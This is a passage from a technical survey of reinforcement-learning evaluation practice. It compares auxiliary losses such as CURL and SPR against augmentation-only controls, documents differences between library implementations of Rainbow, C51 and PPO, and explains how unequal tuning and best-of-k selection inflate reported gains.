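The full method beats the plain agent by 0.13. The auxiliary loss adds 0.06 to an agent that trains on original images but only 0.01 to one that already trains on crops. Both figures for the loss are correct, and the second is the relevant one for someone who already uses crops.

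Other bundled changes also need controls. If the new method makes two updates per step or averages five networks, the control arm should do the same. The control needs the method's extra layers only if they help compute the agent's values or actions, since layers that serve only the auxiliary loss can't affect play once that loss is removed.

Srinivas and colleagues added a loss-only arm in a later version of their paper. The loss alone roughly doubled plain SAC's scores on DMControl after 500,000 steps, and scores on most tasks improved further when SAC also trained on crops. So the loss helps an agent that doesn't otherwise use crops. Two other methods from 2020, RAD and DrQ, serve as the augmentation-only arm (augmentation means random changes to training images, such as crops). Srinivas and colleagues describe both as CURL without its contrastive loss and acknowledge that both surpass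 CURL on DMControl and Atari. They argue that CURL is still the better choice when rewards are scarce, because its loss doesn't depend on them. That defence is reasonable, but it is separate from the claim that the loss raises scores on these benchmarks.

### Nineteen losses against augmentation alone

In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (2022), Li, Shang and colleagues made this comparison for many losses at once. They took CURL's code and replaced the contrastive loss with others, leaving almost all other settings alone, which gave them 19 versions including CURL itself. Some versions reconstructed the screen or detected how far an image had been rotated, and others predicted rewards, actions or future states. They ran each version ten times for 100,000 steps on six DMControl tasks. All the versions trained SAC on the same crops, so the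 exact control is SAC with crops and no extra loss.

Li and colleagues score each agent relative to the others. For each task, they take the agent's interquartile mean, subtract the average over all agents and divide by the standard deviation across agents. They then add up the results for the six tasks. An agent with a score of 6 is therefore one standard deviation above the average agent when its results are averaged over the tasks.

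| Agent on DMControl | Relative score |
|---|---|
| SAC, no augmentation | −8.9 |
| SAC with crops | 1.0 |
| CURL (crops and contrastive loss) | 1.1 |
| DINO, the best single loss, with crops | 4.0 |
| DrQ with the same crops | 3.9 |
| RAD with its own augmentation | 5.3 |
| Best searched mixture of losses | 5.5 |
| DrQ with its own augmentation | 6.0 |

Adding crops to SAC raises its score by 9.9, and the contrastive loss then adds only 0.1. CURL scored higher than SAC with crops alone on three of the six tasks and lower on the other three.

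Eleven of the 19 versions failed to improve on SAC with crops, and none matched RAD or DrQ. Li and colleagues conclude that training a self-supervised loss jointly with the reinforcement-learning loss does not meaningfully improve on augmentation alone.

Their numbers support a slightly weaker claim. Eight versions beat the exact control arm, and DINO, which trains the encoder to give matching outputs for two crops of an image without using mismatched pairs, beat it by 3.0. RAD and DrQ mostly shift the image instead of cropping it, so their lead over DINO partly reflects a better choice of augmentation. With the same crops as the other agents, DrQ fell to DINO's level. The best of 19 candidates usually looks better than it is, because some of its lead is luck. But the losses may have had poor settings, since a separate test suggested that some would do better with a lower learning rate.

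A mixture of losses might do better than any single one, so Li and colleagues ran an evolutionary search over the weights of six losses and the strength of the crops. The first search used one task, a simulated running cheetah, with a population of 50 candidates over 15 generations, and trained each candidate five times. A later search used all six tasks together and produced the mixture in the table, which narrowly beat RAD but not DrQ. That mixture was tested on the same tasks used to select it, which gave it an advantage, so the result is strong evidence against large hidden benefits from combining these losses.

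The Atari results were different. On seven games, with DER as the base agent and 20 runs per game, training on cropped images lowered the relative score from 2.1 to −2.2. Reconstructing the screen was the only loss that clearly beat plain DER, with a score of 4.8. In this set-up, CURL uses cropped images only for the contrastive loss and the original screens for Rainbow's own loss, so plain DER is the right control. CURL scored −0.5 against plain DER's 2.1, so the contrastive loss seems to have lowered the score.

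Srinivas and colleagues reported that CURL beat DER on all seven of these games, whereas Li and colleagues found an improvement on four. The results differ most on Battle Zone, where CURL averaged 14,870 in the original paper and had an interquartile mean of 5,100 in the later one. Luck is unlikely to explain this gap, because the worst of the 20 original runs scored 7,900, so a difference in code or scoring rules is more plausible.

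Li and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to reach for a cube. SAC learned nothing useful without augmentation, but SAC with crops alone beat CURL, DrQ and a mixture of auxiliary losses found by search. The best augmentation therefore depends on the task, and a paper that tries only one may be comparing its method against a weak control.

### Self-prediction on Rainbow

Li and colleagues did not test Self-Predictive Representations (SPR), which has the best evidence of a gain beyond augmentation. In *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) use an encoder to turn the current screen into a vector. A small network takes that vector and the agent's next actions, and predicts the vectors for the next five screens one after another. The loss is lower when each predicted vector points in the same direction as the vector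 for the actual screen, whatever their lengths.

SPR came with several other changes to DER. It added small random shifts and brightness changes to the images, used a different encoder, counted 10 real rewards in its targets instead of 20, and made two updates per step instead of one. With augmentation it also dropped the frozen copy of the network that DQN uses for its targets. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore ran their modified Rainbow without the SPR loss, using the same hyperparameters and random seeds. Each cell gives the mean and then the median human-normalised score on Atari 100k:

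| | No augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Rainbow | 0.240 / 0.204 | 0.480 / 0.346 |
| Modified Rainbow with SPR | 0.463 / 0.307 | 0.704 / 0.415 |
| Gain from SPR | 0.223 / 0.103 | 0.224 / 0.069 |

The loss helps in both columns, and its gain in the mean is almost the same with and without augmentation. This is consistent with the loss doing something that augmentation does not. The paper's abstract reports a 55% improvement in the median over the previous best method, DrQ, but the loss improves the median by only 20% over Rainbow with the same augmentation.

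The measured benefit of SPR depends on whether scores are summarized by the median or the mean. Schwarzer and colleagues warn that a handful of games usually determine the median, and the mean is sensitive to a few very high scores. SPR also takes longer to train, at 4.6 hours per game against 2.1 for the control. The control could have made more updates if it had been given the same computing time as SPR, which might have raised or lowered its scores.

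They also tried other losses on the same augmented Rainbow:

| Auxiliary loss | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.480 | 0.346 |
| SPR, five steps ahead | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| SPR, one step ahead | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| SPR, current screen only | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| Contrastive, current screen only (similar to CURL) | 0.379 | 0.200 |
| Contrastive, five steps ahead | 0.506 | 0.172 |
| SPR with plain squared error | 0.047 | 0.040 |

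Every loss in this table except full SPR has a lower median than no auxiliary loss. SPR seems to work because it predicts several steps ahead. The CURL-like loss lowers both averages, which agrees with the Atari results of Li and colleagues. However, the alternatives ran with hyperparameters chosen for SPR, so some might do better with their own.

The plain squared error fails because it lets the encoder give every screen nearly the same description, a useless solution that DeepMDP warns about. Li and colleagues tested a version of future prediction that also used squared error and predicted only one step ahead. It did very badly on DMControl, with a relative score of −6.2. That result is therefore weak evidence about SPR.

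### A loss found by automated search

*Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) searched for a single new loss instead of a mixture of known ones. Each candidate uses some of the states, actions and rewards in a short sequence to predict others, which gives about 7.5 × 10²⁰ possibilities. An evolutionary search on three DMControl tasks trained 100 candidates at a time and kept the best quarter to produce the next generation. The winning loss uses a state and the three actions starting from it to predict the next two states, the reward for the first of those actions, and the reward from the step before it.

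During the search, every arm had the same hyperparameters and one of the controls was SAC with the same crops, so that comparison isolates the loss, although each candidate had only one run per task. The final tests on images are less informative because the winner trained with larger batches than in the search, most of the baseline scores came from the CURL paper, and the only plain SAC had no crops. The winner scored 449 on the cheetah task after 100,000 steps, against 299 for CURL and 128 for SAC. Li and colleagues got 388 from RAD, which has no auxiliary loss, and RAD scored higher than the winner on three of the six tasks. These scores show why the final tests needed SAC with crops, but they don't show that RAD is as good as the winner, because the two papers used different code and averages.

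The better evidence comes from 18 tasks in which the agent receives positions and velocities instead of images. No agent used augmentation, and the SAC control had the same encoder and hyperparameters. The winning loss beat every baseline on 12 of the tasks. On one task, in which a simulated humanoid has to stand, it scored around 300 after a million steps, while SAC scored 7. CURL's loss did worse than SAC on 14 tasks. Without crops, its two versions of each observation are identical, so the encoder learns very little from matching them.

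### Auxiliary tasks in an ensemble

In *Ensemble and Auxiliary Tasks for Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Maulana and Lee (2021) combined auxiliary tasks with an ensemble of five Rainbow networks that choose actions by averaging their estimates. They kept DER's settings and gave each network a different task, such as predicting the reward, the agent's own action or the total change in pixel brightness. The full method is called RENAULT, and the control, REN, is the same ensemble without the tasks.

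| Agent on Atari 100k | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DER | 0.285 | 0.161 |
| REN (ensemble only) | about 0.41 | 0.204 |
| RENAULT (one task per network) | 0.456 | 0.251 |
| RENAULT with all five tasks on every network | 0.383 | 0.234 |

The ensemble accounts for about three quarters of RENAULT's improvement in the mean and about half in the median. The auxiliary tasks account for the rest. RENAULT beat REN, the ensemble without those tasks, on 17 of 26 games, but with only three runs per game, the tasks' contribution is uncertain.

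Comparing against REN isolates the effect of the auxiliary tasks, but only for an agent that already has an ensemble. No experiment adds an auxiliary task to a single Rainbow. This matters because Maulana and Lee think the tasks help partly by making the five networks differ, so that their errors cancel out. The network that predicted the agent's own action seemed to benefit little from its task, yet retraining the ensemble without that task lowered performance substantially. Giving all five tasks to every network also did worse than giving each network one, although it also cut each task's weight to a fifth. If the tasks help because they make the networks differ, they might add little to a single Rainbow.

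### Self-prediction in current agents

These matched comparisons date from 2020 to 2022. SPR has since become part of a base agent, BBF, so improving on BBF doesn't show whether SPR still helps. For example, when Feigenbaum and colleagues averaged five copies of BBF, they measured the effect of an ensemble, as Maulana and Lee did with REN.

SPR's gain on the modified Rainbow is good evidence that self-prediction can improve on augmentation alone, but it doesn't show how large the gain is on BBF. SPR may help BBF more, because BBF's frequent updates reuse a small amount of experience so heavily, or BBF's other components may already provide most of the benefit. The gain can be measured by comparing BBF with a control that sets the weight of the SPR loss to zero and keeps the same network, augmentation and number of updates.

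## Differences between implementations of the same agent

Comparing agents with and without an auxiliary loss is a fair test of the loss when both run on the same code, but comparisons across papers rarely meet this condition. One group may use Rainbow from a public library while another uses a different library or writes its own version, and both call the result Rainbow. These implementations can differ in anything from missing components to the values used to fill in for missing frames at the start of a game.

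### What "Rainbow" and "C51" contain

The first version of Rainbow in the Dopamine library has only three of Rainbow's six additions to DQN. Castro and colleagues chose the three that Hessel and colleagues had found most important, and a later version in the library has all six. The name "Dopamine's Rainbow" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper also gives the version or lists the components.

DeepMind's *DQN Zoo* (2020) is a collection of reference agents that aims to copy each published algorithm as closely as possible. CleanRL, a library that puts each agent in a single file, has a Rainbow with all six additions to DQN. In rlpyt, another library, the name "Categorical DQN" is ambiguous. It normally refers to C51, but according to rlpyt's *Deep Q-Learning Implementations*, the library's Categorical DQN also has options for double Q-learning, duelling networks, multi-step returns and prioritised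 replay. With all four switched on, the agent has five of Rainbow's six additions.

| Paper or library | "C51" | "Rainbow" |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers | DQN with distributional prediction | All six additions |
| Dopamine, 2018 | Its Rainbow agent with one-step returns and uniform replay | Three of the six |
| Dopamine, later full version | As in 2018 | All six |
| DQN Zoo | Close copy of the published agent | Close copy of the published agent, with all six |
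| CleanRL | DQN with distributional prediction | All six |
| rlpyt | Distributional prediction, with up to four more additions as options | Five of the six, without noisy networks |

Two agents with the same components can still have different settings. Dopamine provides one configuration file that follows each published agent and another with the library's own defaults. For C51 and Rainbow, the main learning settings are:

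| Setting | C51, published | C51, Dopamine default | Rainbow, published | Rainbow, Dopamine default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames before the first update | 200,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Frames between refreshes of the frozen copy | 40,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Frames over which random exploration declines | 4 million | 1 million | None (noisy networks) | 1 million |
| Learning rate | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.0000625 | 0.0000625 |

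Castro and colleagues moved Dopamine's C51 towards Rainbow's settings so that users could compare the library's agents on more equal terms. As a result, Dopamine's C51 explores much less early in training than the original. After 1.2 million frames, it picks 1% of its actions at random, compared with about 75% under the published settings. Those frames are a small part of a 200-million-frame run, but the difference could easily be noticeable in a study with a budget of a few million frames.

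In Dopamine, C51's default learning rate is four times Rainbow's, so switching on multi-step returns and prioritised replay in C51 doesn't by itself produce Dopamine's Rainbow. Fedus and colleagues kept the default settings when they tested their multi-horizon task on both agents, so the learning rate is another possible reason for any difference between the gains on the two agents.

The name "IQN" is similarly ambiguous, because the published agent uses one-step returns in its target while Dopamine's default uses three-step returns. Hessel and colleagues found Rainbow sensitive to the number of steps. They tried one, three and five, and three gave the best final performance.

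Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER) also has more than one implementation. The original adds up 20 real rewards before using the network's estimate of later rewards, and a 2021 reimplementation adds up 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 0.82 in the original and 0.90 in the reimplementation. The longer target relies less on the network's estimate but includes more of the randomness and outdated decisions in the stored experience. An auxiliary method could help one version more than the other, and a paper that reports a gain "over DER" could have used either.

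### Gaps in the published descriptions

A team that writes an agent from the paper alone faces a different problem, because the settings in even a careful paper may not match those in published code. Hessel and colleagues wrote that their agents without noisy networks reduced random exploration over the first 250,000 frames. Dopamine's files for Rainbow use 250,000 agent steps, which is a million frames. The library's other Rainbow settings convert correctly between the two units, so somebody probably wrote "frames" for "steps" or the reverse. As a result, a team that follows the paper will reduce exploration over a quarter as many frames as a team that uses Dopamine.

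Rainbow's table of settings lists an initial noise level of 0.5 for its noisy networks. In a footnote, Hessel and colleagues explain that they generated the noise on a GPU, where they warn that the software's random numbers could be unreliable, and suggest that 0.1 may work better for anyone who generates it on a CPU. A reader who uses a CPU and misses the footnote could start with five times the suggested noise.

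Library documentation can misstate how an implementation differs from the original. CleanRL's page on Rainbow lists one difference, the use of Adam instead of RMSProp, but the original also used Adam. CleanRL's *Categorical DQN (C51)* lists as a difference that, in the original, the game rejected the agent's chosen action a quarter of the time. This probably doesn't apply to C51's main scores. Bellemare and colleagues did test C51 in games with added randomness, but apparently as a separate experiment, and Dopamine's file for the published C51 uses the deterministic game.

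### Checking a new implementation against published scores

Researchers usually check a new implementation by seeing whether it reaches the published scores. Even the original researchers don't always match those scores closely. The C51 paper and the Rainbow paper report medians for C51 that are 14 points apart, although Will Dabney co-wrote both.

CleanRL ran its C51 three times on each of three games, for 10 million agent steps instead of the usual 50 million:

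| Game | CleanRL, 10 million steps | Rainbow paper's C51, 10 million steps (read from a chart) | C51 paper, 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 462 ± 70 | about 500 | 748 |
| Pong | 19.5 ± 0.7 | about 20 | 20.9 |
| Beam Rider | 9,593 ± 2,270 | about 12,000 | 14,074 |

At equal training length, CleanRL's agent scores close to the original on Breakout and Pong and about 20% lower on Beam Rider. Beam Rider scores vary enough that this difference may be due to chance. CleanRL also reports scores from training, when the agent takes more random actions than in the original evaluation. The shortfall doesn't indicate a fault in the implementation, but an agent with a shortfall this large would be a poor baseline for measuring a 10% gain.

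DeepMind had a more modest goal for DQN Zoo, to reproduce the mean and median scores over all 57 games. It ran each agent five times per game and reports that the results match on average. It also warns that results on single games may differ because of the version of the game file, the emulator, or the exact method used to shrink the screen image before it is passed to the network. Such differences may average out over 57 games, but they are less likely to in a paper that tests its auxiliary method on only five or ten.

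### Differential testing

*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measures how much implementations of the same algorithm can differ. It uses differential testing, a software engineering technique in which a tester gives the same input to several programs that should do the same job, then compares the outputs. If two sorting programs return different lists for the same numbers, the tester can tell that at least one has a fault without knowing the right answer.

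Training an agent is random, so two runs of a single program already disagree. Hundal and colleagues therefore treat a set of hyperparameters as the input and the scores from many runs as the output. They compare the scores in two main ways:

- The share of runs that beat a given human-normalised score. Above 1, they call a run superhuman.
- The probability that a run of implementation X beats a run of implementation Y on the same game, averaged over games. With five runs each there are 25 pairs. If X wins 18 and ties 2, the probability is (18 + 1) / 25 = 0.76.

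To estimate how much chance could have changed either figure, they repeatedly resample the runs at random with replacement, keeping the number of runs per game fixed, and recalculate the figure to get a 95% confidence interval. They count X as better than Y only if the interval for the probability lies above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. For single games they use a one-way analysis of variance, a standard test of whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain.

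### The DQN pilot

The researchers began with a small pilot on DQN, training five implementations with the same hyperparameters on three Atari games, five times each. One of the implementations was their own. They couldn't install the original DQN code, so they used Dopamine's version as the reference because DQN's creators had vouched for it in an online discussion.

Most of the implementations did worse than Dopamine's. Some ended with low scores, and others varied widely from run to run. Hundal and colleagues then read the code and found two differences between Dopamine and Stable Baselines3, another popular library.

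Implementations differ in how they fill the network's input at the start of a game. The network reads the last four frames together, but only one exists at the first step. Stable Baselines3 fills the other three slots with copies of that frame, so the scene looks motionless, whereas Dopamine fills them with zeros, so the scene appears after three black frames.

The other difference, which they consider more important, is when exploration starts to decline. Stable Baselines3 starts reducing the share of random actions immediately, while Dopamine waits until the agent has filled part of its replay buffer. Both can set the same length for the decline, so the difference wouldn't show up in a table of hyperparameters.

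The pilot shows that DQN implementations can produce different results under matched settings. It doesn't show why, because the researchers did not rerun the agents with either detail changed. Three games are also too few to estimate how common such differences are.

### Five implementations of PPO

The large test used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead of DQN. PPO learns the probability of each action directly and limits how much one update can change it. It was chosen because it stores about a thousand past situations, compared with about a million for DQN, so the servers could train eight PPO agents at once but only two DQN agents.

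Hundal and colleagues tested the original PPO code from OpenAI's Baselines library and the versions in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. They trained each implementation five times on each of 56 games, using the same hyperparameters throughout. The study took about 10,000 GPU hours.

In Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL, 50% of the runs achieved superhuman performance, compared with fewer than 15% in RLlib and Tianshou. A researcher who chose RLlib or Tianshou for convenience could have ended up with a far weaker agent under the same name.

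Some of that gap may come from how the researchers set up the libraries. They followed each library's own code examples, and Tianshou's developers later traced its poor results to a misleading example, so the algorithm's code may have been fine. The result still matters in practice, because a user who followed the same example would have had the same weak agent. RLlib's developers had not responded about PPO when the paper appeared, and the cause of its PPO results is unknown.

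The three stronger implementations did not differ significantly across all 56 games together, but their average scores differed significantly on nine individual games. With 56 tests at the 5% level, chance alone should produce about three such differences, so some of the nine may be flukes. Dividing the 5% threshold by 56 to allow for this leaves four significant differences, on Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull.

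### Tracing the causes

The researchers looked for causes by finding a difference in the code, removing it and running the agents again. They found three candidates.

The first was the length of an episode. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL stopped each game after 108,000 frames, which is 30 minutes of play. Baselines used an older interface that allowed longer games. When the researchers gave Baselines the same limit, three of the nine differences disappeared:

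| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with the 108,000-frame limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |

The longer limit more than doubled the score on Atlantis and lowered it by ten points on each of the two sports games. An error in one setting can therefore make the same implementation look better or worse depending on the game. This setting was in the interface to the games, outside the PPO code, so someone comparing two versions of an algorithm might not check it.

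The other two possible causes were gradient clipping and gradient averaging. Clipping shrinks very large updates, and the libraries used different functions for it. Only Baselines used averaging, which combines the updates from several parallel processes. The differences remained when Hundal and colleagues turned off clipping in all three implementations, and also when they turned off averaging in Baselines.

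Scores still differed in six games. By the stricter threshold, they differed only in Chopper Command, where Baselines scored about a seventh as much as CleanRL, and the episode limit barely changed this. Developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL suggested that differences might also come from how the code treats an episode that runs out of time and whether it limits changes to the agent's value estimates. The paper doesn't test either.

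The 50% and 15% rates describe PPO and don't carry over to Rainbow or C51. PPO has no large replay buffer or frozen copy of the network, so it avoids some of the choices that separate DQN implementations, but it requires others that DQN doesn't. For the DQN family, the direct evidence is the three-game pilot and the documented differences between libraries. It is reasonable to expect similar problems in Rainbow, which has more parts to get wrong.

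The choice of games also affects which differences a comparison detects. Researchers with limited computing power sometimes test on only five Atari games, chosen to predict the overall score. Hundal and colleagues calculate that any of the recommended subsets would have missed six of the nine differences.

### When the implementation changes the conclusion

Differences in scores are less worrying if all implementations lead to the same conclusion. To test whether they do, Hundal and colleagues repeated part of a 2017 study that had recommended hyperparameters for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions such as joint forces. The original study used a simulated running cheetah. The researchers kept its settings but used the DDPG code from Stable Baselines3, with five runs for each hyperparameter option.

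| Choice | 2017 conclusion | Result with the other implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Network layers | 400 and 300 units beat both alternatives | 400 and 300 tie with 100 and 100; both beat 100, 50 and 25 |
| Reward scale | No rescaling is best | No clear difference between the three options |
| Batch size | 128 beats 64 and 32 | 128 beats 64 and 32 |

They describe two of the three outcomes as flipped, but "not confirmed" would be more accurate, since in both cases a clear win became a tie and no option went from best to worst. With five runs on a single task, a tie may also mean that the test was too small to detect a real advantage. Still, the 2017 study was meant to help people choose settings, and someone who followed its advice in another library might have gained nothing.

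The weight λ on an auxiliary loss is a hyperparameter, like network size. If the best network size can depend on which DDPG implementation a team uses, the best λ may depend on which Rainbow implementation it uses.

Hundal and colleagues searched the papers accepted by two major conferences in 2023, NeurIPS and ICML, to find out whether researchers assume that implementations are interchangeable. Among those with "Reinforcement Learning" in the title and references to at least two popular libraries, they found 16 that made this assumption. They found another seven from other venues. The search was too selective to show how common the practice is, and they did not establish that any of the 23 papers reached a wrong conclusion.

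Some of these papers used a version of an algorithm other than the original. This is harmless for measuring a gain if the new method and its control use the same version. Other papers used two implementations of one algorithm in the same paper, which is much riskier. On Double Dunk, for example, PPO scored −13.4 in Baselines and −2.7 in Stable Baselines3. A group that built its new method on Stable Baselines3 and took its control from Baselines would have measured a gain of 10.7 points even if the method had no effect.

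### Earlier and later comparisons of libraries

In a 2017 paper, Henderson and colleagues compared public codebases for DDPG and for trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, on simulated robots. Even with matched hyperparameters, agents from different codebases for the same algorithm learned at very different rates and reached different scores. Henderson and colleagues advised researchers to check that a baseline implementation performs as well as the original before comparing anything with it.

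*How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared PPO, SAC and TD3 (a successor to DDPG) across three newer libraries, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL, again on simulated robots. The main experiments covered eight tasks and four sets of hyperparameters, with five runs for each combination of algorithm, library, task and hyperparameters, for a total of 1,440 runs.

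Of Janssens's results, 39% were statistically similar to the scores in the original papers, 32% were worse and 30% were better. Some of the mismatch probably arose because Janssens used a later version of the simulator than the original papers did. A reimplementation can also be stronger than the original, and an auxiliary method added to a stronger base agent may have less left to improve.

The thesis is most useful for its line-by-line reading of the code. Several settings with the same purpose turned out to work differently:

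- SAC and TD3 move their frozen copies a little towards the current network at each update. In most code, a value of 0.005 means that the copy moves 0.5% of the way. TorchRL stores one minus that value, so a user who typed 0.005 there would move the copy 99.5% of the way and lose nearly all of its steadying effect.
- For PPO, Stable Baselines3 and TorchRL ask for the size of each batch, while CleanRL asks for the number of batches. Entering 32 in both places gives different training.
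- When several copies of the environment run in parallel, Stable Baselines3 counts the steps of all of them towards the training budget for SAC and TD3. CleanRL counts one step for the whole group. With four copies, its agent gets four times as much experience from the same stated budget.

Implementations also differ in how they handle timeouts, an issue that developers had mentioned to Hundal and colleagues. Suppose a robot is balancing well when the episode reaches its time limit. It has just earned a reward of 1, and the agent's estimate of the future reward is 90 if the episode continues. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1, because the robot did not fall. Code that treats the timeout as a failure sets the target to 1. CleanRL's PPO does this, yet it clearly outperformed the other two libraries on a double-pendulum balancing task. Janssens suspects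 that timeout handling explains the gap, which would mean that the less correct method led to better results. He didn't test this in isolation, and CleanRL's developers had seen no significant effect from it.

With the same hyperparameters, the ranking of the three algorithms mostly stayed the same across libraries, although the size of the lead varied. When each library used its own default settings, the ranking arguably changed in about half of the experiments. These results are mildly reassuring for claims such as "SAC beats PPO on this task", but less so for auxiliary methods, where the size of the difference is usually the whole result.

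Janssens left a setting at its default in all the libraries if any one of them didn't let users change it. As a result, TD3 had a larger network in Stable Baselines3 than in the others. Some of the apparent differences in code are therefore differences in settings, and the thesis tests few of the individual causes.

### What a reader can detect

Some of these differences are deliberate. Castro and colleagues left three of Rainbow's six additions out of Dopamine's version and gave C51 new settings, and they documented both decisions. A reader can discover such changes if a paper names the library and its version. If the paper only cites Hessel and colleagues for "Rainbow", the reader will assume the agent has all six additions. The configuration file is better evidence than the name because it gives the settings the agent used.

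Other differences come from valid choices that a paper's table of hyperparameters rarely includes, such as how to fill missing frames, when exploration starts to decline and how to shrink the screen image. To find them, a reader has to check the code in the release that the paper used, because libraries change and a link to the repository may lead to a different agent two years later.

Bugs are even harder to detect, because the researchers using the code don't know about them either. While preparing their main study, Hundal and colleagues found an inconsistency in version 2.2.0 of RLlib's SAC, which RLlib's developers later confirmed. A year later, it was still present in version 2.34.0. Reading a paper won't reveal such an error, and reading the code may not either.

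If the paper's control, plain C51, scores far below the published C51 under similar conditions, its code or settings probably differ, and the auxiliary method may be compensating for a weakness that other versions don't have. This check would catch a failure as large as RLlib's or Tianshou's with PPO. It works much less well on averages alone. The three stronger PPO implementations looked equivalent over 56 games, though one scored a seventh as much as another on Chopper Command.

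## Unequal tuning of baselines and new methods

A comparison between two agents is unfair if a team carefully tunes only one of them, even when both run in the same code. The best-known example involves Rainbow and dates from the start of the Atari 100k benchmark.

### SimPLe, DER and OTRainbow

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) proposed the budget of 100,000 steps to test an agent called SimPLe. SimPLe trains a large network to simulate the game by predicting the next screen and reward from the last four screens and the agent's action. It then uses PPO to train a second network, which chooses the actions, inside this simulation. The second network plays the real game to collect more data, and the cycle repeats 15 times. By the end, SimPLe has taken 102,400 steps in the real game and 15.2 million in the simulated one.

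Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with the Dopamine library's Rainbow on 26 games. On more than half of them, Rainbow needed at least twice as much experience to reach SimPLe's score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as much. They describe spending considerable time tuning Rainbow, but they tuned it to do well after a million steps because researchers rarely tested agents on fewer. They then compared it with SimPLe at 100,000 steps.

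Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had a theoretical reason to doubt the result. A replay buffer works like a perfect model of the situations the agent has already seen, so training on simulated steps that start from those situations should teach an agent no more than replaying the real ones equally often. In 100,000 steps, Rainbow makes only about 20,000 updates with its published settings, compared with about 98,000 for DER, the version Van Hasselt and colleagues retuned.

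| Setting | Rainbow, published | DER |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the first update | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Steps between updates | 4 | 1 |
| Real rewards in the target | 3 | 20 |
| Image-processing layers | 3 | 2 |
| Units in the hidden layer | 512 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.0001 |
| Experiences kept | 1 million | All |

The higher learning rate appears only in an appendix, so a team working from the main text would build a slightly different agent. Van Hasselt and colleagues did not search exhaustively, and they expected further tuning to improve DER.

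Their scores for each game give these human-normalised averages:

| After about 100,000 steps | Median | Mean | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe, first version | 0.098 | 0.365 | 10 |
| DER | 0.161 | 0.285 | 16 |

Van Hasselt and colleagues report in their text that DER beats SimPLe on 17 games and leads by roughly 25% in the median, but their listed scores give 16 wins and a lead of 64%. SimPLe has the higher mean only because of its scores on Krull and Crazy Climber. They also ran Rainbow with its published settings, and it scored lower than DER, though they only plot that score and don't list it.

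Update frequency mattered most. Going back to one update every four steps hurt DER more than shortening its returns from 20 steps to five. With five-step returns, DER still roughly matched SimPLe. Quadrupling the batch size, so that the agent replayed as much experience in fewer updates, did not make up the difference.

Kacper Kielak's *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) compares SimPLe with OTRainbow, a retuned Rainbow. The two were about even game by game, but OTRainbow's median was more than 10 percentage points higher. SimPLe needed almost four times as many network updates, not counting the training of its simulator. Kielak concluded that extra updates, rather than the learned model, explained SimPLe's original advantage over Rainbow.

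SimPLe also improved, and in the final version of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues report that DER and OTRainbow each beat it on 13 games and lose on the other 13. SimPLe's best results came from training its simulator five times as long, which raised its Ms Pac-Man score from 763 to 1,480, above DER's 1,204. Castro cites the comparison between Rainbow and SimPLe as a case where proper tuning made Rainbow significantly stronger. That is fair for SimPLe's first version, but the tuned Rainbow agents were roughly level with the improved one.

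Tuning doesn't explain all of the difference between the two Rainbow baselines, because Dopamine's Rainbow also lacked three of DER's components. Van Hasselt and colleagues better isolated the effect of settings by comparing Rainbow's published settings with their own.

### Why choosing the best score inflates it

Tuning can raise a reported score even when no setting is better than any other. Suppose a team tries k equally good settings and reports the best. Their scores differ only by luck, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and are independent of each other. The highest of them will usually be above the average, and the expected lead grows with k:

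| Settings tried | Expected lead, one run each | Expected lead, three runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.33σ |
| 8 | 1.42σ | 0.82σ |
| 30 | 2.04σ | 1.18σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 1.45σ |

Averaging three runs reduces the standard deviation to σ/√3, or 0.58σ, and the lead shrinks in proportion.

In a constructed example, an auxiliary loss has no effect, the base agent scores 1.50 on average, and σ is 0.10. A team tries eight weights for the loss, with three runs each, and reports the best average, which it can expect to be about 1.58. If it runs the control with only one setting, it will report a gain of about 0.08 on average, which is more than the 0.05 that the Rainbow group found in the invented case.

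The team can remove this bias by training the winning setting again with new random seeds and reporting only the new runs. The winner's first scores were high by chance, but the new runs play no part in selecting it, so its expected score falls back to 1.50. Combining the new runs with the old ones would reduce the bias but not remove it. Searching eight settings for the control arm as well would make the two biases cancel on average, provided the scores in both arms are equally noisy.

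In practice, some settings are better than others. If the true averages of the eight settings have a standard deviation of 0.08, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.06, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10. The best observed score then exceeds the mean of the eight by 0.14 on average. Of that lead, 0.08²/0.10², or 64%, is real, so new runs of the best setting would show a lead of about 0.09. The comparison is still unfair if only one arm was tuned, because part of the 0.09 may come from a better learning rate that would have helped the control just as much.

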